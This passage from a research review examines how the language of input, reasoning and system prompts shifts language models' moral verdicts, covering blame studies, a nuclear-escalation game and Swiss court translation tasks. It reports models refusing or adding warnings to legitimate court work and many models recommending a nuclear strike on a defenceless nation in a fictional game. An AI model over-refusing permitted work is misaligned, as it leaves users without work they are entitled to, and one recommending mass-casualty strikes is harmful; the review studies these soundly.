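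By this standard, the evidence for a general language effect is weaker than one might expect from the number of models and languages tested. Jin and colleagues measured both variation between languages and variation between paraphrases, but on different scales, so we can't tell from their figures which is larger. The Arabic topic ratings have a clear direction but come from a single small test. Language probably changes some verdicts, since differences appear with several kinds of question and with both human and machine translations, but it is still uncertain how much of the change remains after allowing for paraphrase.

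### Every language changes at once

Even a perfectly controlled version of this design could not show which translated part caused a change in the model's choices. Vida and colleagues changed the language of the system prompt and the scenarios together, and the model answered with a number and no written reasoning. Farid and colleagues changed the language of the instructions, the dilemma and the reasoning.

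Two effects could also cancel out. Suppose that reading a dilemma in Arabic makes a model harsher by ten percentage points and reasoning in Arabic makes it more lenient by ten. A comparison of all-English with all-Arabic conversations would find no difference, even though both changes affected the verdict. The design also can't detect a mismatch effect, because the dilemma and the reasoning are always in the same language.

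## Separating the language a model reads from the language it reasons in

Mismatched conditions can reveal effects that cancel out when the whole conversation is in one language. If reading a story in Arabic raises a model's rate of blame by 10 percentage points and reasoning in Arabic lowers it by 10, the four conditions might have these rates:

| | English reasoning | Arabic reasoning |
|---|---|---|
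| English input | a = 50% | b = 40% |
| Arabic input | c = 60% | d = 50% |

The two matched conditions, a and d, have the same rate, but b is 10 points below it and c is 10 points above.

### Three effects from four conditions

The effect of the input language is the difference between the averages of the two rows:

input effect = (c + d)/2 − (a + b)/2 = 55 − 45 = 10 points.

The effect of the reasoning language is the difference between the averages of the two columns:

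reasoning effect = (b + d)/2 − (a + c)/2 = 45 − 55 = −10 points.

The interaction measures whether the effect of one language depends on the other. Switching the reasoning from English to Arabic changes the rate by b − a for an English story and by d − c for an Arabic one, so

interaction = (d − c) − (b − a) = a + d − b − c.

In the example this is zero, because Arabic reasoning lowers the rate by 10 points in both rows. The mismatch effect compares the average of the mismatched conditions, b and c, with the average of the matched ones:

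mismatch effect = (b + c)/2 − (a + d)/2 = −interaction/2.

The mismatch effect is therefore half the size of the interaction, with the opposite sign. If mixing languages made the model 6 points harsher, b would rise to 46% and c to 66%, so the interaction would be −12 points and the mismatch effect would be 6 points.

The same four numbers also show that Arabic reasoning now lowers blame by 4 points for English stories and 16 points for Arabic ones. With only two languages, we can't tell whether mixing languages makes the model harsher or Arabic reasoning has a stronger effect on Arabic stories, because both describe the same pattern. Only tests with more language pairs could give us reason to prefer one description.

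### A mismatch effect on the length of answers

Mixing languages can go with a large change in how much a model writes. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, asked five models 68 questions about ethics, culture, health and social life. They asked in English or Norwegian and requested answers in either language. These are the average lengths in words:

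| | Answer in English | Answer in Norwegian |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 428 | 204 |
| Question in Norwegian | 268 | 345 |

The mismatched conditions average 236 words and the matched ones 386, a mismatch effect of about −150 words. The interaction is twice that, about 300 words.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that the prompts make this hard to interpret. In the mismatched conditions, a cue such as "answer in Norwegian" came before the question, while the matched conditions had no cue, so the cue alone might have shortened the answers. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving a language instruction in every condition, including those where the model would have used that language anyway.

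Answers in Norwegian to English questions were 52% shorter than all-English answers in words but only 25% shorter in tokens, because the tokenizer used for the count splits Norwegian words into more pieces. Most of the models were also limited to 1,000 tokens per answer, and 58 of the all-Norwegian answers appear to stop in mid-sentence, compared with 13 to 21 in each of the other conditions. Without the limit, the mismatch effect would probably have been larger. The researchers didn't record what position the answers took on questions such as whether it is ever ethical to lie, so the study provides no evidence about moral judgment.

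### Blame in English and Chinese

In *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (2025), Li, Kang and De Bie found that translating 847 Reddit posts changed the verdicts of five models. In a 2026 study, Li and colleagues examined whether the language of the input or of the reasoning caused the change. They used the same posts and added 1,048 moral conflicts adapted from CMoralEval, the Chinese benchmark that Farid and colleagues also used. They rewrote the Chinese items as first-person stories to match the Reddit posts.

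Nine models released in 2025 completed all four combinations of English and Chinese. Two others, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when explicitly instructed to, so the study has only their matched results. Every condition included an instruction about the reasoning language, which avoids the problem with the Norwegian cues.

For each model, the researchers calculated how much the rate of blame changed when they switched one language and held the other constant. They ignored the direction of the change, so a rise of 5 points and a fall of 5 points both count as 5. These are the averages over the nine models, in percentage points:

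| Language switched | Reddit conflicts | Chinese-derived conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Input | 3.5 | 3.3 |

Reasoning in Chinese generally made the models more lenient. Input language had no consistent effect, since reading the stories in Chinese made some models harsher and others more lenient. In a pooled statistical analysis of all nine models, reasoning language had a reliable effect in both sets, and input language had no reliable effect in either.

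It also found no reliable interaction (p = 0.49 for the Reddit conflicts and 0.55 for the others), and the two estimates had opposite signs. So there is no evidence here that the models share a mismatch effect. Individual models could still have mismatch effects that cancel out in the average, as their input effects do.

The published rates for the separate models don't quite reproduce the averages. Applying the researchers' formula to them gives effects of 11.3 points for reasoning language and 7.2 for input language on the Reddit conflicts, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese-derived ones. Reasoning language has the larger effect either way, but the effect ranges from about 1.6 to 3 times that of input language.

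Some of the Reddit rates also conflict with the published flip rates. Grok 4's rate of blame for English stories rises from 34% to 54% when its reasoning changes to Chinese, yet its published flip rate is only 12%. Even allowing for rounding, a rise that large requires at least 19% of the verdicts to change. Unusable answers might explain part of the gap, but these rates are too uncertain to calculate a mismatch effect for each model.

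### Flips that cancel out

Switching the input language and switching the reasoning language flipped similar shares of verdicts, but the reasoning language changed the overall rate of blame about twice as much in both sets of conflicts. On the Reddit conflicts, switching either language flipped an average of 18% of verdicts. On the Chinese-derived conflicts, switching the input language flipped 16%, compared with 13% for the reasoning language.

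Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so 18 flips in 100 verdicts can leave the rate of blame unchanged or move it by up to 18 percentage points.

Li and colleagues counted how often verdicts changed in each direction for eight models judging the Reddit conflicts. They compared 13,017 pairs of answers to the same story in the same language, which differed only in whether the researchers had asked for reasoning in English or Chinese. The verdict differed in 2,518 pairs, changing from blame to no blame in 1,710 and the opposite way in 808. The net change is (1,710 − 808)/13,017, or 6.9 points towards leniency, close to the average of 7.2. The changes caused by the input language were more evenly balanced. For a model with 18% of its verdicts flipped and a net shift of 3.5 points, about 11% moved in one direction and 7% in the other.

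Some of the flips may have little to do with language itself. Li and colleagues had no English paraphrases for comparison, so the 18% for input language could mostly reflect rewording. Rewording alone flipped about as many verdicts in the test by Jin and colleagues. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' outputs usually become more varied when the models reason in a language other than English. Where answers are randomly sampled, that added variety could also produce flips in both directions.

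Ignoring direction makes the average shifts slightly larger, because random increases and decreases no longer cancel out. If 18% of verdicts on 847 stories flipped in random directions, the rate of blame would typically move by about 1.2 points. The 3.5-point shift for input language is larger than this, but some of it is probably noise.

The two switches also tend to flip verdicts on the same stories. If they acted independently, about 29% of Reddit verdicts would differ between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions, after allowing for verdicts that flip twice, but only 21% did. Li and colleagues interpret this kind of overlap as a shared fragility.

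A change of language may be most likely to affect a model's verdict on borderline stories, where the model is close to undecided and any change can tip it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that changes of verdict were concentrated in such stories when researchers altered the point of view or the structure of the prompt. For those stories, changing the language may matter no more than any other change.

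### Differences between models

The twofold average describes few of the models. To check their translations, Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment with Chinese versions from Google Translate. Eight models completed it, with these average shifts in percentage points:

| Model | Switching the input | Switching the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 6.7 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.8 | 10.4 |
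| Nemotron Nano | 0.8 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Average | 3.3 | 7.8 |

The input language and the reasoning language mattered about equally in five of the eight models. The other three account for the difference between the average effects, especially Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu. Without Ernie, the averages are 2.9 points for the input language and 4.9 for the reasoning language.

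Li and colleagues had asked language models to adapt the first translations to Chinese culture where appropriate. In one story, YouTube became the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and a text message became a WeChat link, so the setting changed as well as the language. Repeating the experiment with Google's translations produced nearly the same average input effect, which suggests that this adaptation was not the main cause of the effect. However, the drop in blame from the all-English to the all-Chinese condition shrank from 5.6 to 2.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

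### Severity and priorities

A model that blames fewer people in Chinese might care about different things, or it might apply the same concerns less harshly. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues had five language models score each story from −2 to 2 on considerations such as care, equality, loyalty, authority and purity. These come from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. For each model and condition, the researchers then fitted an equation of the form

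log-odds of blame = β₀ + β₁ × care + β₂ × equality + ...

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Each coefficient from β₁ onwards measures how strongly a consideration pushes the model towards or away from blame. β₀ is the model's baseline severity, its log-odds of blame for a story that scores zero on every consideration.

Switching the reasoning language changed the baseline, β₀, by an average of 0.36 on the Reddit conflicts and 0.39 on the others, about twice as much as switching the input language did. When Ernie read English stories, β₀ fell from 0.22 with English reasoning to −0.73 with Chinese reasoning. For a story with all scores at zero, that lowers the probability of blame from 55% to 33%.

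The order of the other coefficients changed much less. Their average rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Li and colleagues conclude that the models' harshness changed more than their priorities.

Li and colleagues' examples seem to suggest otherwise, but they aren't typical, since they were chosen because the verdict had flipped and the moral considerations had changed a great deal. In one, a woman learns from her husband's background check that her brother has a secret daughter, and she tells their parents. The all-English verdict blamed her for violating her brother's privacy, while the all-Chinese verdict excused her because she had acted out of concern for the family. The examples also compare only matched conditions, so they can't show which language was responsible.

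The equations are a better guide to the general pattern, but they also have limits. A few coefficients can stay in the same order while their sizes change, and the five models that scored the stories agreed well about care but much less about purity.

### What the instruction changes besides the language

The instruction assigns the model the role of a native Chinese speaker as well as a language, and the role itself could make the model more lenient. Some explanations suggest a Chinese point of view. In one Reddit story, a couple ask the relatives staying with them not to shower together. The English original doesn't mention China, but in the all-Chinese condition the model excused the couple partly because shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture".

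Li and colleagues tested this by instead instructing three models to answer in Chinese but apply exactly the ethical principles they would use in English. They used 30 stories and counted how often each verdict differed from the one under the standard English prompt.

| Model | Flips with the "native speaker" instruction | Flips with the "same principles" instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 50.0% | 36.7% |
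| Qwen3 | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 7.7% |

The researchers describe these as reductions of 27%, 12% and 33% and conclude that a persona can't explain the whole effect. The percentages are consistent with a drop from 15 flips to 11 for Ernie, from eight to seven for Qwen and from three to two for Claude, so the reductions for Qwen and Claude would each come from a single story. The new instruction removed the persona but also told the model to keep its principles constant. Without a second English prompt for comparison, there is no way to know how many verdicts would have flipped after any change of wording. The persona could still explain much of the effect.

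The models also did not always reason in the language requested. With English stories, all nine reasoned in Chinese 98% to 100% of the time when asked. With Chinese stories, six usually complied with a request to reason in English, but DeepSeek and Grok did so only about three quarters of the time, and Ernie did so in 37% of the Reddit cases and none of the Chinese-derived ones. Among the six compliant models, switching the reasoning language changed the rate of blame by 5.2 points and switching the input language changed it by 3.5, a ratio of about 1.5, compared with 2 for all nine models. Among the other three, the changes were 10.7 and 3.1 points.

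A model that ignores a request to reason in another language may still change its judgments in response to that request. By the researchers' count, Ernie never reasoned in English in either condition. Yet on the Chinese-derived conflicts in Chinese, it blamed the writer in 44% of cases when the instruction called it a native English speaker and in 32% when the instruction called it a native Chinese speaker. Because it reasoned in Chinese both times, the language of its reasoning can't explain the 12-point gap, so the wording of the instruction probably caused it.

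*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) measures how well a model follows an instruction to reason in a given language by splitting the reasoning into sentences, identifying the language of each one and calculating the share in the intended language. Dropping the answers that fail such a check can change what an experiment's result means, because a model may ignore the instruction mainly on certain kinds of story, and the remaining stories would then differ between conditions.

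Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, plan instead to group every answer by the language they asked the model to reason in, even if it used another. Medical researchers call this intention to treat. It keeps the comparison fair, but it measures the effect of asking for a language, which may differ from the effect of reasoning in it. Their protocol covers English and seven other languages on problems with exact answers, and it has no results yet.

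An experimenter can also set the reasoning language without giving the model an instruction, assigning it a nationality or asking it to change its attitude. In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) began the model's reasoning with a word or phrase in the chosen language, such as "Okay" for English or "Primero" for Spanish, and let the model continue. Two of the larger models then stayed in that language more than 97% of the time.

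Tam and colleagues used this method to test whether four models would respond harmfully to 2,000 toxic prompts. With Chinese prompts, 7.7% of responses were harmful after an English opening and 7.4% after a Chinese one. With Japanese prompts, the shares were 9.9% and 9.5%. The gap was largest with Russian prompts, at 11.5% after an English opening and 16.1% after a Russian one. These small differences suggest that changing only the reasoning language may have little effect on average. But refusing a toxic request is a different task from judging a family quarrel, and nobody appears to have repeated the blame experiment with this method.

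The same study shows that the language a model reasons in can affect its accuracy. On mathematics problems in Japanese, the four models averaged 85% correct when they reasoned in English and 66% when they reasoned in Japanese. For Chinese problems, the figures were 88% in English and 86% in Chinese. A model that reasons less well in a language could also misread moral stories more often in that language. But the small gap for Chinese makes this a weak explanation of the results from Li and colleagues.

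*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that a model trained to reason in Japanese scored lower than a comparison model on tests of commonsense morality. The training consisted mostly of mathematics, coding and logic, so the model may have lost some social judgment for reasons unrelated to Japanese.

### Shorter reasoning

The median Chinese reasoning also had only about a quarter as many characters as the median English reasoning. Li and colleagues note that shorter explanations tended to accompany lenient verdicts, so deliberating less may have led the models to excuse people in Chinese. But character counts exaggerate the difference in length, because an English word takes several letters and a space, while many Chinese words take only one or two characters. Chinese text with a quarter of the characters can have nearly the same content.

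It is also unclear how much the amount of reasoning matters. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values built from structured scenarios, found that models made the same choice with reasoning on or off in 90% to 97% of cases. If removing the reasoning changes so few choices, shortening it should change even fewer. Language also had only a minor effect in that test. However, an earlier study by the same researchers, which used direct questions about attitudes, found that changing the language mattered more than changing the model.

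*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), however, reports that step-by-step reasoning consistently shifts the values that models express, for example towards pleasure and achievement. The two findings are compatible if reasoning moves a model's leanings slightly without changing most of its choices, though in borderline stories a slight shift may be enough to change the choice. To rule out length as a cause, an experimenter could compare English and Chinese reasoning with similar amounts of content, or add a condition with no reasoning.

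Li and colleagues also used software that compares meanings across languages to check whether verdicts flipped mainly where the English and Chinese reasoning differed in content. Overall, 19% of verdicts flipped when the reasoning language changed, compared with 14% in the quarter of pairs with the most similar reasoning. Differences in content therefore explain some of the flips, but many occurred when the model had written much the same thing in both languages. Those flips could come from the instruction, the language of the final answer or processes inside the model that don't appear in its written reasoning.

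### A nuclear game in four languages

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested a decision with far higher stakes. Two fictional nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource. The model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons. Beta has none and can't retaliate. After nine rounds of escalation, the model chooses an action for the tenth and last round on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (nuclear launch). A launch destroys Beta and guarantees victory. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win, and it doesn't mention civilians or morality.

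In the three scenarios, Alpha was losing badly, level with Beta, or so far ahead that it would win without a launch. Touchent ran each scenario 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese on nine models. The table shows how often the models launched in English and Japanese.

| Model | Losing: English | Losing: Japanese | Level: English | Level: Japanese | Winning: English | Winning: Japanese |
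|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 90% | 93% | 17% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Five other models | 93–100% | 93–100% | 83–100% | 87–100% | 79–100% | 85–100% |

Japanese made the three Claude models and Gemini Pro less likely to launch in at least one scenario. The other five (GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) launched nearly every time in every language. Touchent concludes that the language matters only if a model already hesitates in English.

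The table only partly supports this. When the two sides were level, Sonnet launched in 93% of the English runs, about as often as some of the five unaffected models, but in only 17% of the Japanese runs. When Alpha was winning, Gemini Flash did not launch in about a fifth of the English runs, and it was no more cautious in Japanese. A model's launch rate in English is therefore a poor guide to whether Japanese will change its decision.

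Switching from English to another language didn't always make a model more cautious. When Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro launched in 53% of English runs but in every French and Portuguese run. When the sides were level, Opus never launched in English but launched in 30% of Portuguese runs. Effects of particular languages would explain these results better than a general effect of leaving English.

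### The same game with mixed languages

Touchent then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the scenario in which Alpha is already winning to separate the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning. Every prompt now included a sentence telling the model that it must think, reason and write all its internal analysis in either English or Japanese. With 30 runs in each condition, the launch rates were:

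| | English reasoning requested | Japanese reasoning requested |
|---|---|---|
| English input | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese input | 80% | 7% |

The formulas from the invented Arabic example give the three effects:

- reasoning effect = (37 + 7)/2 − (93 + 80)/2 = 22 − 86.5 = −64.5 points
- input effect = (80 + 7)/2 − (93 + 37)/2 = 43.5 − 65 = −21.5 points
- mismatch effect = (37 + 80)/2 − (93 + 7)/2 = 58.5 − 50 = 8.5 points

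All three have the same margin of error, because each compares the average of two conditions with the average of the other two. For a launch rate p, the variance of the estimate from 30 runs is p(1 − p)/30. Adding the four variances, dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 6.6 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points, on either side of each of the three estimates.

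The reasoning effect therefore lies between about −77 and −52 points, and the input effect between about −34 and −9. The interval for the mismatch effect, about −4 to 21 points, includes zero. Sonnet may launch more often when the languages differ, but this experiment can't establish that. An experiment would need about 140 runs per condition to have a reasonable chance of detecting a true mismatch effect of 8.5 points.

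Both the reasoning instruction and the input language mattered, but the reasoning instruction had about three times the effect. Touchent attributes the change to the reasoning language and not the input language, partly because the drop from 93% to 80% when the input language changed could be chance. That comparison uses only half the data. In the other half, where the model reasoned in Japanese, changing the input language lowered the rate from 37% to 7%, and the average change across both comparisons is clearly below zero.

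These intervals cover only the randomness in repeated runs of one model on one scenario. They don't show how much the results would vary with a different story, another translation or a reworded instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so a quirk in its Japanese could have contributed to the input effect. A translation quirk can't explain the fall from 93% to 37%, because the prompt stayed in English in that comparison and only the requested reasoning language changed.

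Without the instruction to reason in a particular language, Sonnet launched in 40% of the English runs of the same scenario. Requiring English reasoning raised this to 93%, while requiring Japanese reasoning left it almost unchanged at 37%. Japanese reasoning might have restrained a model that the instruction had made more aggressive, which is close to Touchent's interpretation. Or the demand for English reasoning may have made Sonnet more aggressive while the demand for Japanese reasoning had no effect. Testing an instruction to think carefully that doesn't name a language would help separate these explanations.

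The written reasoning also may not have influenced the decision. The prompt required the number for the action to come before the reasoning, so if Sonnet followed this format, it had already chosen when it began to explain. It may have reasoned privately beforehand, but Touchent could observe only the visible output. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the models wrote out their reasoning before they gave a verdict.

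This affects how to interpret the moral language in Sonnet's explanations. When Alpha was winning, 80% of the Japanese explanations and 43% of the English ones used terms such as "civilians", "genocide" or "moral cost", though none of these terms were in the prompt. Among the English runs, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 whose explanations used such terms and in 11 of the 17 whose explanations didn't. Touchent takes this as a sign of a different way of reasoning. But if the explanation came after the choice, the moral terms may only justify a decision not to launch. Touchent also compiled the list of terms after reading the explanations, so the count is exploratory.

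Touchent suggests that Japanese has stronger associations with the human suffering caused by nuclear weapons, and points to everyday compound words for people, pianos and streetcars that survived the atomic bombings. The explanations rarely refer to that history directly. The Japanese name for Hiroshima appears once in 8,646 explanations across all models and languages. French also reduced Sonnet's launches from 40% to zero when Alpha was winning, which Japan's history can't explain.

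In the Japanese version of the prompt, both the standing rules of the game and the situation in the final round were in Japanese. The input effect of 21.5 points therefore includes the effects of both the system prompt's language and the scenario's language.

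## When the system prompt and the user's messages are in different languages

The company with an English system prompt and an Arabic-speaking customer might want to know whether translating the prompt would change the advice she gets. To test this directly, researchers would write the same prompt and dilemma in both English and Arabic, then compare the model's verdicts in all four combinations. No published experiment appears to have done this with moral dilemmas, either in a single exchange or over a longer conversation, so the evidence is indirect.

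Existing studies of dilemmas don't fill this gap. Farid and colleagues and Touchent translated the instructions along with the dilemma. Li and colleagues kept the instructions in English, so even their all-Chinese condition paired an English system prompt with a Chinese story. If that mismatch pushed most models in the same direction, they would have found a consistent effect of presenting the story in Chinese, and they didn't. This is only weak evidence against a large mismatch effect, because the Chinese text itself could have had an opposite effect that cancelled it out.

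Long conversations may add other problems. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on extended conversations, reports that when the language changes between turns, models often lose track of what earlier words refer to or reply in the wrong language. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) includes a test of mixed languages over several turns, but it covers question answering, not moral choices.

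### English prompts for questions in other languages

The study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They assembled 1,000 system prompts at random from 10,000 short instructions, such as "You are a mathematician" and "Let's think step by step." They gave these prompts to three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, along with questions in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. In one setting every system prompt was in English, and in the other it was in the language of the question.

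The questions came from three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers academic subjects, MATH500 contains difficult mathematics problems, and UniMoral asks for moral judgments. The published comparison pools all three:

| | English system prompt | System prompt in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| Spread in accuracy between languages (standard deviation) | 10.4 points | 10.0 points |
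| Questions with the same answer in all five languages | 26.5% | 26.8% |

English prompts did slightly worse on all three measures, and the difference in spread was statistically significant. The two settings are identical for English questions, so the gap in accuracy comes entirely from the other four languages, where it averages about 0.8 points. Zhang and colleagues chose models of this size partly because small changes in wording and language affect them, so the gap may be smaller in larger models.

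Many moral verdicts can change even when the gap in accuracy is small, because changes towards and away from the human answer cancel out. A change in the moral answers could also be hard to see in an average that includes mathematics and academic questions.

The study also can't isolate the effect of a language mismatch, because it tests only three of the four necessary combinations, leaving out a Hindi prompt with an English question. If a model does better on Hindi questions with a Hindi prompt, the reason could be that the languages match or that the Hindi version of the prompt works better for questions in either language.

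The content of the system prompt seems to matter more than its language. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic search to find better combinations of instructions, all in English. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer in all five languages to 24% of the UniMoral questions under the random prompts and 47% under the improved ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share rose from 29.5% to 40.5%, and for Gemma 3 12B it stayed at about 49%. The search selected prompts partly for this kind of consistency, so the comparison favours content over language. Still, translating the prompts raised consistency by only 0.2 points across the three benchmarks.

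A system prompt could also affect a verdict by changing the language the model reasons in. When the random English prompts came before Hindi questions, the models wrote 41% of their reasoning steps in Hindi and 26% in English. For Chinese questions, the shares were 61% in Chinese and 14% in English. Some of the prompts told the models to use several languages, which probably explains much of the rest. Zhang and colleagues don't report the same figures for translated prompts, so it is unclear how much of the English reasoning the English prompts caused. But reasoning language made a difference in the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Touchent, so a test of system prompts needs to record it.

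### Changing only the language of the instructions

Two classification studies changed the language of the instructions but not the text to be classified. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) asked six models whether social media posts and news reports described human-rights violations. The posts were in Russian and Ukrainian and the reports in English. Professional translators put the instructions into several other languages, including Lingala and Burmese, and native speakers checked the results.

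The language of the instructions made little difference to the F1 scores of four commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and GPT-4.1 mini), whose standard deviations across languages were between 0.01 and 0.03. The standard deviations for two downloadable models were higher, at 0.05 for Llama 3 8B and 0.15 for Mistral 7B. Nemkova and colleagues attribute the commercial models' stability to alignment training, not size. However, the two downloadable models were small, with 8 and 7 billion parameters, and had also been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison can't show whether training or size explains the difference.

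Instructions in Lingala or Burmese never matched the language of the posts or reports, but Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek scored at least as well with them as they did on average. The scores may hide a change in strictness. Across languages, these three models missed roughly 28% to 35% of the violations, while the commercial models reportedly missed fewer than 15% with Lingala and Burmese instructions. If both figures describe the same texts, the models were more inclined to flag violations when instructed in those languages, which would be closer to a change in moral judgment than any difference in their F1 scores.

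More recent models also seem stable on a task further from ethics. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, asked models to label social media posts in five languages as joyful, sad, angry or fearful. They wrote the instructions first in Italian, then in the language of each post. For the three best systems not trained on the task, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, this changed the F1 score by less than one point out of 100. Matching the languages mattered no more than rewording the prompt, which changed their scores by about one point.

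Most posts in such a test have a fairly clear answer, and a slight influence won't make a model label a furious post as joyful. It could still change the verdict in a dilemma where the model is close to undecided. These studies therefore make it unlikely that strong models misunderstand instructions in another language, but they provide less evidence about how such models decide hard cases.

### Refusals at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court

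In a study of court documents, matching the languages had a clearer effect. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses language models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries. Some rulings describe violent and sexual crimes in detail, and models sometimes refuse to process them or add a warning. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 100 especially severe passages, each in German, French, Italian and English. They combined these into 5,200 requests and ran each three times.

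In a translation request, the passage, the output and the instruction can each be in a different language. An instruction to translate a German passage into French, for example, can be written in German or French. The researchers left out instructions in a third language because few people would write them.

Two of the models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B, refused often enough for a comparison. Writing the instruction in the passage's language rather than the output language raised the odds of refusal by a factor of about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. If a model refused a passage 6% of the time with the instruction in the output language, switching the instruction to the passage's language would raise that rate to about 9% for Llama and 14% for GPT-OSS.

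The combination of languages must matter to this result, because each of the four languages serves equally often as the instruction language on both sides of the comparison. Any steady tendency to refuse instructions in, say, French therefore cancels out. But the instruction always matches the language of either the passage or the output, never both. Refusals might rise because the instruction matches the sensitive text or because it differs from the language the model has to write. Instructions in a third language, which the researchers left out, could help separate these explanations.

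The output language affected Llama's refusal rate more than matching did. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of those into German. GPT-OSS refused translations into Italian most often, at 9.0%, compared with 8.2% for French and 6.6% for German. Wuhrmann and colleagues suspect that developers' safety training covers languages unevenly.

None of these requests had a system prompt. In a smaller test on Llama alone, the researchers added system prompts that ranged from a single sentence identifying the model as an assistant at the court to a longer text explicitly permitting sensitive content. They wrote the court prompts in all four languages and ran each version once on 500 requests, half of which Llama had previously refused or answered with a warning. The one-sentence prompt halved the refusal rate, and Llama refused even less often when a system prompt was in the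 same language as the instruction in the user's message.

Wuhrmann and colleagues say that a larger analysis is needed to confirm these effects. One reason for caution is that the 500 requests were unevenly divided between languages, with 182 in English and only 54 in Italian. If every system prompt ran in all four languages, English prompts made up 36% of the matched runs but 21% of the mismatched ones, while Italian prompts made up 11% and 30%. If English system prompts reduce refusals more than Italian ones do, whatever the language of the request, a simple comparison of matched and mismatched runs would make this look like a benefit of matching. The main experiment doesn't have this problem because its languages are balanced.

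### Why matching could raise and lower refusals

The two results are compatible because they concern different pairs of texts. In the main experiment, the instruction was in the same language as a description of a crime. In the smaller test, a system prompt that explained the court's legitimate purpose was in the same language as the user's instruction.

Perhaps two texts influence the model more strongly together when they are in the same language. An instruction in German might tie the request more closely to the disturbing German passage, while a German explanation of the court's work might make a German request seem more legitimate. This is speculation, but it could be tested with a system prompt that tells the model to be careful with sensitive material. If the speculation is right, writing that prompt in the language of the request should raise refusals instead of lowering them.

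For moral advice, the effect of a mismatch would then depend on what the system prompt asks for. Suppose the company's English prompt told the model to put family harmony first. If the model follows instructions less closely when the customer writes in another language, the Arabic-speaking customer would get advice less focused on harmony than an English-speaking customer would. If the prompt only asked for short, polite answers, the same mismatch might not change what the model advises.

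Refusals are poor evidence about a model's moral verdicts because they depend largely on how its safety training treats the material. A model that refuses to translate a ruling about an assault might still condemn the defendant in all four languages if asked. In a footbridge dilemma, however, the model has to choose between two outcomes, and its choice can change without a refusal.

Refusal also depends partly on chance. Across the five models, 19% of the requests led to a refusal or a warning in at least one of the three runs, but only 6% did so in all three. If moral verdicts vary as much between runs, a single run per condition would be unreliable for any one dilemma.

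### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct experiment would vary the language of the system prompt and the language of the dialogue independently. With English and Arabic, this gives four conditions, and matched and mismatched conditions can be compared as they were for input and reasoning languages. The system prompt should be as neutral as possible, with no moral advice or mention of nationality. A second version could include a moral instruction, such as to keep promises, to test whether a mismatch weakens its effect.

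The experimenter also has to account for the language the model reasons in. One option is to fix that language, for example by supplying the first words of the reasoning as Tam and colleagues did, and to run all four conditions once with English reasoning and once with Arabic. When the reasoning is in English, it differs from the language of the system prompt in one matched and one mismatched condition, and the same is true of the language of the dialogue. Any separate effect of either difference therefore cancels out when the matched conditions are compared with the mismatched ones.

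The other option is to let the model choose its reasoning language and record which one it uses. This is closer to what the Arabic-speaking customer would experience, and it includes any effect an English prompt has by leading the model to reason in English. Comparing only the runs in which the model reasoned in Arabic could then be misleading, because those runs may involve different dilemmas in each condition.

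Prompt wording needs as much attention as language. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write neutral passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages and measured where each passage fell between the model's own arguments for and against. About 88% of the variation was between passages with the same model, language and topic, which they attribute to differences in prompt wording. This variation was just as large at temperature zero. Language accounted for about 7.5% of the total, mostly by shifting different topics in different directions.

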